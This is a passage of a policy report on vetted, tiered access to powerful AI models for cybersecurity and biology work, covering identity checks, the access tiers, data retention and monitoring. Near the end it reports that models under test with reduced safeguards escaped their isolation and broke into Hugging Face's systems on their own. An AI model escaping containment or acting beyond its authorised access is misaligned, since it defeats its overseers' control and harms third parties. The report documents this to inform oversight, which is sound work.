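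The drawback is that everyone else loses access to the whole model. An accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet could not use Mythos Preview, even though she posed no threat to anyone's network. Defenders outside the 40 organisations could not use it either, and some of them presumably ran systems that attackers wanted to get into.

The restriction on the whole model lasted less than three months. Once Anthropic had stronger classifiers, it released Fable 5 to the public and restricted only Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The accountant could now use the new model for her spreadsheet, but the older one would answer an unapproved security engineer's sensitive questions.

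Anthropic has kept this division through two more releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available and that Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is divided the same way.

OpenAI restricted Astra too, but much more briefly. In early August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave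 Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were due to follow "in the coming days".

OpenAI held back Astra's help with advanced cybersecurity work for longer, at first offering it only to a small group of testers. The company declined to name them (Fortune, 2026). It also conceded that the limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

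### What each OpenAI tier unlocks today

OpenAI has changed the names it uses for its programme, which makes older announcements hard to follow. It launched Daybreak in May 2026 as a wider cybersecurity initiative, and for a time described Trusted Access for Cyber as Daybreak's "governance model". *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide for business customers, now describes Daybreak Access and Trusted Access for Cyber as the same programme, with two tiers called Blue and Red.

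What a tier unlocks depends on the model. The table gives the terms on OpenAI's help page after the release of GPT‑6.2 in November. "Reduced" means the model refuses security work less often.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced |
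| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

GPT‑6.2 Astra is therefore generally available with standard safeguards, but only customers with Red can get it to refuse less. Blue has no effect on it. When OpenAI announced the first Astra's rating in September, it said access for advanced security work would expand through Blue after the initial testing. The current terms fall well short of that, because a Blue user gets reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Astra only if OpenAI has also approved their organisation for Red.

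Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest why OpenAI has been cautious. The institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, then asked the models to break into it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT‑6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT‑6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time.

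Blue loosens the safeguards on the model that failed, but customers need Red for the two that succeeded. A Red customer may not be able to do everything the institute did, since some safeguards remain even at that level. But the test was cheap, so a dishonest customer would need little money once the refusals were gone.

GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI built on Astra, is at the top. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers. Approval for Red is not enough to use it, so OpenAI in effect has an unnamed third tier.

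The two named tiers also differ in who can join. Any adult may apply for Blue as an individual, but only businesses may apply for Red. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. An independent researcher who applies today can therefore expect fewer refusals from GPT‑6 Sol, but not from the newest models. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations.

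The main prohibitions apply at every level of approval. From the start, OpenAI prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI also states that no contract or purchase guarantees admission.

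### Shorter lists in biology

Developers have been more selective in biology. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions, and Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted partners in the life sciences. By contrast, anyone over 18 can apply for Daybreak Blue.

The main argument for wide access in cybersecurity is weaker in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to millions of computers. A biologist who learns how a virus might become more dangerous cannot respond as quickly, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute. More trusted users would still mean more useful research, but it is less clear that they would prevent the harms that the same knowledge makes possible.

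Institutions also supervise the people who work in them. A university laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens usually has safety staff and rules about who may enter, so a developer can rely partly on checks that already exist. The drawback is that a capable biologist at a small company or a poorly funded university may be unable to get access.

### Wide access or a short list

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued for wide access in the same month that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its 40 or so partners. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI criticised limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners". It argued that attackers already get useful help from existing models and will not wait for better ones, and that advanced abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long. If the lead these companies hold is temporary,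 a developer should use it to equip as many defenders as it can.

That month OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme as a whole, but it released the permissive GPT‑5.4‑Cyber first to a smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". The company wanted to decide by objective criteria, such as proof of identity, so that legitimate users of every size could qualify.

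The short list also has a good argument in its favour. Much of the world runs on the same few operating systems, browsers and software libraries. If the companies that maintain them find and fix the flaws, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to the model. Forty well-chosen organisations might therefore provide a large share of the protection that thousands would. Each additional customer also adds staff who could misuse the model and accounts that criminals could steal.

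This argument is weaker for problems that no software maker can fix. A hospital may have set up its own server badly, or may run old equipment that no longer gets updates, and someone has to examine that particular network. The share of total risk that comes from such problems matters a great deal to the dispute, and neither company has published an estimate.

A year earlier, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed "differential access", meaning that developers should deliberately give defenders better access to AI cyber tools than attackers get. Their approaches range from promoting access to low-risk capabilities, through managing access, to denying it by default for the most dangerous ones. Even at the strict end, they would give some defenders priority so that those defenders can prepare before attackers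 obtain similar capabilities. On this scale, Blue is an example of managed access, and Mythos Preview was close to denial by default, with an exception for selected defenders.

In practice the two companies now look more alike than they did in April. Both offer the public a powerful model with strict safeguards and reserve the least guarded version for organisations they have approved. OpenAI still offers broader access, because Blue admits individuals and covers several capable models, but its top tier has become about as selective as the approach it criticised. This seems a sensible way to settle much of the dispute, since the case for wide access is strong for a model that failed the institute's test and much weaker for one that passed it every time.

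OpenAI's criteria give some reason to think that gatekeeping also favours large firms. In April the company said it would prioritise "industry actors whose defensive work can protect thousands or millions of downstream users". Its current help page lists an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity among the factors the company weighs. Both criteria are reasonable if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. But unlike an identity check, they require judgement, and a large security company will nearly always do better on them than a small one.

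Competition between security firms makes this more serious. Ordinary Daybreak customers may use the models only for internal work. A firm that wants to build them into its products has to go through a separate partner programme, whose first members included Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and several of the largest consulting firms. A start-up outside the programme would have to compete with products containing a model it cannot offer. If the models are as useful as OpenAI believes, the programme gives a considerable advantage to firms that were already ahead.

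OpenAI argues that large firms are the best way to reach small organisations. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the staff to run these models themselves, so the company plans to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. This is probably right for a rural water utility, which needs protection for its systems far more than direct access to the models. However, it leaves the utility dependent on a supplier and doesn't help a start-up.

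OpenAI has also tried to reduce the cost of access. In September its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a package of $1 billion in subsidised access, plus training and technical help. The company also funds security researchers to work with the volunteers and small teams who maintain widely used free software, and more than 30 projects had signed up by June. These teams are easy to overlook in a system that favours large organisations. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year in 94% of the widely used projects studied. Subsidies make access cheaper for these maintainers, but an individual maintainer still cannot apply for Red.

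The remaining objection is that AI companies should not make these choices at all. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, agree with OpenAI that access should tighten as systems become more capable, but they want regulators or independent bodies to run the tiers. They point out that tiers set by developers are quick to introduce but lack independent verification, and that legal thresholds are slow and coarse despite their authority. They prefer an independent body to publish the criteria and certify each system's tier.

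Published criteria would at least show the start-up what it had to prove, and would make it harder for a developer to favour its best customers. But an outside body would have to work much faster than standards bodies usually do. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, released two generations of Astra with different rules for each, and added a model that needs separate approval. A body that took six months to assess each arrangement would still have been assessing the first when OpenAI introduced the last.

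## Checking people and organisations before admitting them

Whoever sets the tiers, someone has to check whether an applicant is a security tester or a virologist. Anthropic avoided much of this problem in 2025 by offering an exemption from its biology classifiers only to organisations with which it had an established relationship. Before granting the exemption, it verified their legitimacy, their basic security measures and their history of complying with its usage policy.

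These criteria suit a drug company that has been a customer for two years. Even an honest new biotech firm would fail two of them, because it has no relationship or history with Anthropic. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were taking applications from cybersecurity applicants they didn't know, so they had to rely much more on documents, descriptions and promises.

### Vetting an individual

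A freelance bug bounty hunter, for example, who earns money by reporting flaws in companies' software, can apply for OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue. She can also apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and is the lowest of three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Individuals cannot apply for a higher tier at either company.

Before an applicant can start OpenAI's identity check, she needs a paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security, with at least one physical security key, a small device she uses to log in. A passkey saved on her phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the secret must never leave the device that holds it. The key makes it harder for someone else to take over her account after she is admitted, but it isn't evidence of her honesty.

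The next step is proof of identity, which Anthropic checks through an outside company, Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the applicant needs a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. If she passes, Anthropic can be fairly confident that the document is real and belongs to her.

A valid passport and a clean record don't show what an applicant intends to do. A first-time criminal can have both, and a gang can pay someone with a clean record to apply on its behalf. Identity checks mostly deter people who would mind being traced.

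An identity check may not establish a user's nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Checking every user's ID would not have fully solved this, since a driving licence usually doesn't show nationality.

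Proof of profession is the weakest step in checking individuals. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work and how they will use Claude, but it doesn't list a professional qualification among the requirements. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and the work they want to do. A liar can easily write a good description, particularly with a language model's help. The developer can still compare the description with what the applicant later does. If an applicant said she analysed malware and then spends a week probing one bank's login page, the developer has a reason to ask why.

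Finally, she accepts the programme's terms. This gives the developer a clear basis for removing her if she breaks them, but someone planning a crime will accept them too.

### Vetting an organisation

For example, a six-person penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access, Anthropic's middle tier, must have an administrator apply on its behalf. Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and for the administrator's own ID. These details show that the company exists and that a real person is applying in its name, but not that the company does any security work.

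For that, Anthropic wants evidence that matches the type of applicant. A testing firm can qualify with any one of several credentials in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation, or a recent credit for finding a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
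- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, though even good evidence doesn't guarantee approval. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

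Requiring all four items makes a fake firm harder to set up. A criminal who registered a company last week would fail the first requirement and would also need two qualified accomplices. But most of the evidence shows competence, and competent people can be dishonest. A well-funded attacker could also buy an old company and hire real testers who don't know whom they are working for.

The firm then has to attest to its security practices, which for Red Team Access include phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Defense Access requires less, although Anthropic is tightening its login rules on 15 December 2026. The firm vouches for itself, and Anthropic doesn't say that it inspects the controls. OpenAI also accepts attestation from organisations. When it introduced Advanced Account Security as a requirement for individuals,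 it let organisations attest instead that their own login system resisted phishing.

OpenAI's application form for organisations works in much the same way. An August 2026 edition with Lithuanian headings, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, collects details of the organisation, the person submitting the form, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the intended use. After submitting the form, that person goes through a short check of their government ID and basic business information.

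The legal terms are stricter than those of a typical software contract. The customer warrants that its answers are true and must report any material change to them, and a false answer is a material breach. If someone uses the approved accounts in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on its liability. OpenAI exempts government entities that the law prevents from agreeing to this. Uncapped liability gives an established firm a good reason to supervise its staff, but a criminal front company has nothing to lose from it.

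### What an employer's approval leaves open

Both companies check the ID of the person who applies. As far as their published procedures show, they don't check the IDs of the colleagues who will use the model. They rely on the employer to do that. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation, all from the team named in the application, while Defense Access has no default limit.

In a hypothetical programme with 500 approved organisations and 75 users at each, 37,500 people have access. If one in 10,000 of them would misuse it, the programme includes about four such people, even if every organisation is genuine and the developer made no mistakes.

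OpenAI addresses this problem in more detail for biology than for cybersecurity. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form requires applicants to show that they have authority to apply and that their research purpose fits their institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

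Comparing the purpose of a request with the institution's mission is an easy and useful check. It would flag a skin clinic that asked for help with viral transmission. It would probably miss a malicious employee of a virology institute, because the same request would fit the institute's mission. The controls on insiders are meant to address this risk, but OpenAI again depends on the institution to run them.

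A record of compliance, which Anthropic required in 2025, is the only evidence here of how an applicant has behaved with the model, but it covers only the violations the developer noticed. A customer with zero data retention, whose prompts the developer doesn't keep, could have a clean record because there was little to review. Two years of good behaviour are also weak evidence of how an organisation's staff would handle an exploit if the organisation has used the model only for marketing copy.

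### Who or what makes the decision

OpenAI wants to automate as many of these decisions as possible. It has automated identity checks for individuals, and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) proposed applying its other criteria more automatically over time. Applicants for the higher tiers had to do more to prove that they were defenders.

There is a good case for automated checks, because they treat a famous security firm and an unknown freelancer alike and can handle thousands of applications. However, software is much better at matching a face to a passport than at judging whether a project makes sense. OpenAI, for example, still weighs the intended use and the risk, both of which require judgement.

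Anthropic doesn't say which steps a person carries out, but its target times give some idea. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. Specialized Access, the top tier, is for testing critical systems such as power grids. It has no target time because Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government.

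Neither company publishes the threshold an applicant must meet, how it weighs the factors, or how many applicants it refuses. An early October version of Anthropic's programme page listed possible reasons for turning an organisation away, including the nature of its work, the legal environment it operates in, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. A later version omits the list.

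Applicants also have little chance to contest decisions. Anthropic provides a help form for failed identity checks and an appeal form for banned accounts. It suggests that applicants refused a place in its cyber programme reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it.

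In August 2026, a customer lost access to Daybreak Blue after more than a month of approved use, according to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Support blamed a technical fault and told the customer to reapply. The new check found them ineligible, and support said it could not restore the old result or change the new one. Two other users reported similar problems. These are the users' own accounts, and some of the users may never have been eligible. But OpenAI has since confirmed that it removed some individuals' access after correcting a fault in its verification process, and has apologised. It still requires them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee that they will regain access.

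### Ten thousand applicants

The developers publish no refusal rates, so this example uses made-up numbers to work out the effect of vetting. Of 10,000 applicants, 10 are malicious. The vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

The developer catches nine malicious applicants and admits one. It also refuses 5% of the 9,990 legitimate applicants, or about 500 people. Less than 2% of the roughly 509 people it refuses are therefore malicious. The share is this low, even though the vetting is fairly accurate, because legitimate applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

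The table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are averages, so 0.1 means that one malicious applicant would be admitted in every ten such rounds.

| Assumption changed | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Share of refusals that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 100 applicants are malicious | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Vetting catches 99% | 0.1 | 500 | 1.9% |
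| Vetting catches 50% | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |
| Vetting wrongly refuses 1% | 1 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Everyone refused applies once more | 1.9 | 25 | 24% |

In most of these cases, a refusal is very weak evidence about the person refused. It would be unfair for an employer or another developer to hold a refusal against someone, and a developer that offers no appeal is turning away mostly innocent people.

Letting people reapply cuts wrongful refusals of legitimate applicants from 500 to 25, but it also nearly doubles the number of malicious applicants who get in. A malicious applicant who has a 10% chance each time and can try every week has a 65% chance of getting in by the tenth attempt. This assumes that each attempt is independent, which is too simple. A firm missing from a registry will fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 10%. A sensible developer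 would therefore look at an applicant's earlier attempts before deciding on a new one.

A developer usually cannot improve one error rate without making the other worse. Suppose it demands more documents, so that vetting catches 99% of malicious applicants but refuses 15% of legitimate ones. On average, the change keeps out 0.9 more malicious applicants and turns away 999 more legitimate ones. It is worthwhile only if admitting one malicious applicant does over 1,100 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate applicant. A ratio that high seems doubtful for routine malware analysis, since refused defenders can often use another tool. It is quite plausible for help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic, which supports the developers' shorter lists in biology.

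Neither company relies on vetting alone. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current form for organisations, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI depends on other safeguards to reduce the risk further.

### Banks and DNA makers

Banks have been checking their customers for much longer than AI developers have. A US bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and for most companies it must also find out which people own or control them. Asking who owns a company would help guard against an attacker who buys an old testing firm. Anthropic's published list of business details includes the registration number but not the owners, although Anthropic's checks may cover ownership.

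Banks must also report suspicious activity to the government, which can compare reports from many banks. The AI developers' application pages describe nothing similar for rejected applicants, so someone whom Anthropic refuses may be able to apply to OpenAI without OpenAI knowing about the refusal. A shared list of rejected applicants would make this harder, but it would also spread each company's mistakes, and in the example above, 98% of the people on it would be innocent.

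Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison, because they sell something that is nearly always harmless but occasionally very dangerous. US government guidance from 2023 recommends that they screen both the customer and the order. If the order matches part of a dangerous pathogen, the company should look more closely at who the customer is and what they want the sequence for.

DNA makers keep checking orders from customers they have already approved. If a respected university ordered a piece of the smallpox genome, the company would still question the order. By contrast, when an AI developer exempts a vetted customer from a classifier, the classifier stops blocking some of the requests that most need a second look. Developers can't practically ask customers to justify every prompt in advance, because a security team can send a model thousands of prompts a day, whereas a laboratory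 may place only a few DNA orders a week. But they could ask for a new justification at the start of each project instead of approving the customer indefinitely.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, has advocated managed access to biological AI tools, under which developers would check users more carefully for riskier tools. Scientists have traditionally shared such tools freely, but supporters of managed access usually argue that a developer cannot take back a tool that people have already downloaded. If the developer runs the tool on its own computers, it can check who is using it and withdraw access later. This burdens scientists who are used to downloading a program and adapting it without asking anyone.

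OpenAI already restricts its GPT‑Rosalind models for biology and drug discovery in this way. According to its safety documentation, GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 is available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance. Anthropic has also been setting up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants.

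### Legitimate applicants who cannot prove it

Vetting favours people who already have the right credentials. An experienced tester who works alone cannot get Red Team Access, even with excellent references, because Anthropic admits only organisations to that tier. If she registers a company, she still needs another certified tester and must wait a year, unless the company earns an accreditation or a CVE credit in its own name. Anthropic's separate list for smaller firms does help a firm of six, which would struggle to meet the standards for a corporate team. Anthropic also says it wants to get these capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can".

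OpenAI helps small organisations mainly by subsidising access, but a subsidy does not help someone who cannot pass the checks. Individuals also have to buy approved hardware keys, a small expense for a consultant in London but possibly a serious one for a student in a country where few shops sell them.

Where an applicant lives can matter more than what they do. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from "most countries", but not digital or temporary paper IDs, so an honest applicant may have to wait for a replacement document. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, though it says it may expand. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a special plan open only to academic laboratories at US universities. A laboratory in Nairobi doing the same work would have to apply through an Enterprise or Business agreement.

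Identity checks can fail even when the document is valid. Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reported in the OpenAI forum post *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that verification of a national ID or passport kept failing and restarting. Another user had trouble on Windows and Android but got through on an Apple device, so the cause may have been the software. Applicants cannot tell whether OpenAI has rejected them, whether it does not accept their country's documents, or whether the check does not work on their device.

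Anthropic's earlier concern about compelled access is reasonable, because an honest researcher may live under a government that can force her to hand over her account. A colleague's reference would not remove that risk, which depends on her country. Excluding someone over a missing or unreadable document is harder to defend, since there are other ways to establish who they are. A developer could accept confirmation from a university or a bug bounty platform that has paid the applicant for years, and have staff examine the cases that the software rejects. This would cost money and slow some decisions, but it would help the people whom automated checks are most likely to refuse by mistake.

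## Controlling use after admission, and how exemptions fail

Vetting assesses an applicant at one point in time, but the customer may then use the model for months. In that time, the customer may hire new staff, take on different work or lose control of an account. A developer that has lifted a safeguard therefore needs other ways to detect and stop misuse.

### What each control needs, and how fast it works

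A testing firm might have an exemption that lets it write working exploits for its clients' systems. If the exemption is limited in what it unlocks, the classifiers that stay on can block a forbidden request before the model answers. The firm only has to describe its work accurately when it applies.

A limit on targets takes much longer to enforce. The firm has promised to attack only systems whose owners have agreed, but a prompt that names a server doesn't show who owns it. The developer learns that the firm has broken its promise only when a monitor, an employee or the victim reports it. The developer could ask the firm to register each client's systems in advance, and could then flag work on any others, but a busy firm would have to update the list constantly.

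Secure credentials work immediately, but only against outsiders. The firm's staff may log in with hardware keys, but its programs usually use an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. A strong login doesn't protect an API key that an employee has pasted into a shared file, so the firm must also store its keys safely and cancel them when people leave. In 2025 Anthropic was paying outside firms to look for leaked keys, especially for markets selling keys from organisations with exemptions. These searches can find a key only after someone has published it or put it up for sale.

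Monitoring has to catch people who hold valid credentials and ask only for what the exemption unlocks. This requires the firm to let the developer examine its prompts and answers, and preferably to give each employee a separate account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a target for how quickly it reviews trusted users' activity. For its own training and testing, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff who cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which may be more than a developer wants to use for every customer.

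Some fields need faster monitoring than others. Anthropic expected a novice weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a reviewer who checked the account every few days would have many chances to notice. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help. Cyberattacks can be much quicker. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT‑6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into the simulated network, so a daily review might come too late.

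Logs let the developer review what a customer did, but keeping them does not by itself prevent misuse. The customer also has to accept that the developer will store its work for a time. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. That period is short compared with the threat Anthropic described in 2025. If a weapons project lasted three months and a reviewer became suspicious only at the end, the evidence from the first two months could be gone.

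Someone has to investigate each alert, and the exempt firm can often explain an odd request quickly if it has named a person who will answer. Anthropic published response times for jailbreaks in 2025. It could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but sometimes needed days to deploy it. Misuse by one exempt customer should be easier to stop than a jailbreak, because the developer can switch that customer's existing classifiers back on.

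A developer can revoke access without the customer's cooperation. OpenAI also lists milder steps, such as lowering a customer's request limits, making it log in again or moving it to a lower tier. These are useful when the developer isn't sure revocation is warranted, since cutting off a firm while it is handling a break-in could hurt the firm's client.

A developer can withdraw a whole model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for every user of Amazon's cloud service, three days after the models became available there (InfoQ, 2026). O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Mythos 5 returned two weeks later, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic could not take back answers that users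 had already saved.

### When the developer keeps no record

Many customers don't want an AI developer to store their prompts. A bank's prompts may contain people's account details. A security testing firm's prompts may describe unfixed weaknesses in a client's systems, so anyone who broke into the developer's logs would find ways into other companies. Eligible customers can therefore ask for zero data retention.

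This takes away much of what a developer needs to supervise an exemption. Automated safeguards can still check each request, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. The classifier still blocks many dangerous individual requests from ordinary customers, but the developer has loosened it for exempt customers.

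When OpenAI introduced the permissive model GPT‑5.4‑Cyber in April 2026, it warned that access to such models "may come with limitations" for "no-visibility uses", including zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who use its models through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request. OpenAI didn't specify the limits, so a security firm with zero data retention couldn't tell from the announcement whether it would get the model with conditions or not at all.

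Anthropic was stricter. Its application form from the same month, *Cyber Use Case*, told organisations with zero data retention that they were not currently eligible for its cyber exemption. In June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention from all business customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether or not they had an exemption. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the policy "a big unforced error" and quoted Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who guessed that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue".

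In August OpenAI offered a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. The customer keeps its prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's automated systems search them for patterns of misuse. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the data encrypted and the customer holds the keys. In both versions, OpenAI's staff learn only an alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose what to share.

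Anthropic soon announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and planned to phase it in from the autumn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a security chief at the bank Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

These systems should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's key, because the customer wants to catch the thief. They work less well when the customer is misusing the model, since the suspect then receives the details and decides whether the developer may see them. The short alerts are also harder to interpret when they concern exempt customers. An alert about exploit writing would be alarming from a company that does no security work, but a testing firm will set off such alerts every day. Someone has to read the prompts to find out whose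 server the exploit was for.

OpenAI's data rules allow it to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. However, it promises the customer written notice in advance, which would warn a dishonest customer, and it cannot recover prompts from before the change.

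Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention, but it now accepts organisations with zero data retention if they already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Eligible customers can also use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, until they move to the new system. Anthropic says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers. That is less reassuring for customers in the cyber programme, because the programme is meant to relax some of those classifiers.

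Third-party cloud hosting causes a related problem because another company may hold the records instead of the developer. On Amazon Bedrock and one version of Google's service, the cloud provider processes customers' data in place of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to its cyber programme only if they use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers who reach Claude through another company's product can apply for the programme's lower two tiers but not for Specialized Access. These restrictions make sense because each extra company between the developer and the user makes it harder to tell who is making a request. On a government's classified network, the developer may not be able to monitor use at all.

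### Five ways an exemption can fail

"Threat variant 4" in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report covers abuse by outside attackers who either gain approval themselves or exploit a genuine customer's access.

An exemption can also fail without an outside attacker. An employee may use the model to commit a crime for personal reasons, a team's work may gradually go beyond what the developer approved, or the customer may sell its access to others. The table lists a likely sign of each failure and an innocent explanation that a reviewer would have to rule out.

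| Failure | Likely sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant approved | The work doesn't match the application, or a target's owner complains | The firm has taken on a new kind of client |
| Access stolen | Requests come from an unfamiliar place or device, or a key appears for sale | Staff are travelling or have changed equipment |
| Insider misuse | One person's requests fit none of the team's current projects | That person has a specialist job |
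| Drift beyond the approved purpose | The share of requests outside the approved work rises over months | The firm's business has changed and nobody told the developer |
| Resale | The account handles more work, on more subjects, than the named team could need | The team has set up automated agents that run all night |

The right response depends on the failure. If someone has stolen a key, the developer should call the customer at once, because the customer can cancel the key and check its own systems. If the customer itself is malicious, calling gives it time to destroy evidence. If the developer suspects an insider, it needs a contact at the customer who isn't the suspect, which is difficult in a six-person firm. If the customer's work has drifted from what was approved, a new application may be enough, provided the new work is legitimate.

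Zero data retention hides some of the five more than others. OpenAI's rules apply it to customer content, which they distinguish from account data and usage statistics. A developer could therefore still notice a sudden jump in the number of requests, which might reveal a stolen key or resale. Drift and insider misuse are much harder to detect this way, because the number of requests may stay the same while their subject changes. A developer that grants an exempt customer zero data retention therefore depends heavily on that customer to supervise its own staff.

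Stolen access may be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. In Anthropic's public challenge, the jailbreaks that worked usually produced less detailed answers than a model without safeguards. Someone who stole an exempt customer's key wouldn't face the classifiers that had been lifted for that customer, although the model itself might still refuse.

A model with reduced safeguards can also cause harm on its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models the company was testing with reduced safeguards escaped the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no person had directed them to. A developer therefore has to monitor what an exempt customer's model does as well as what the customer asks for.

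### The cases on record

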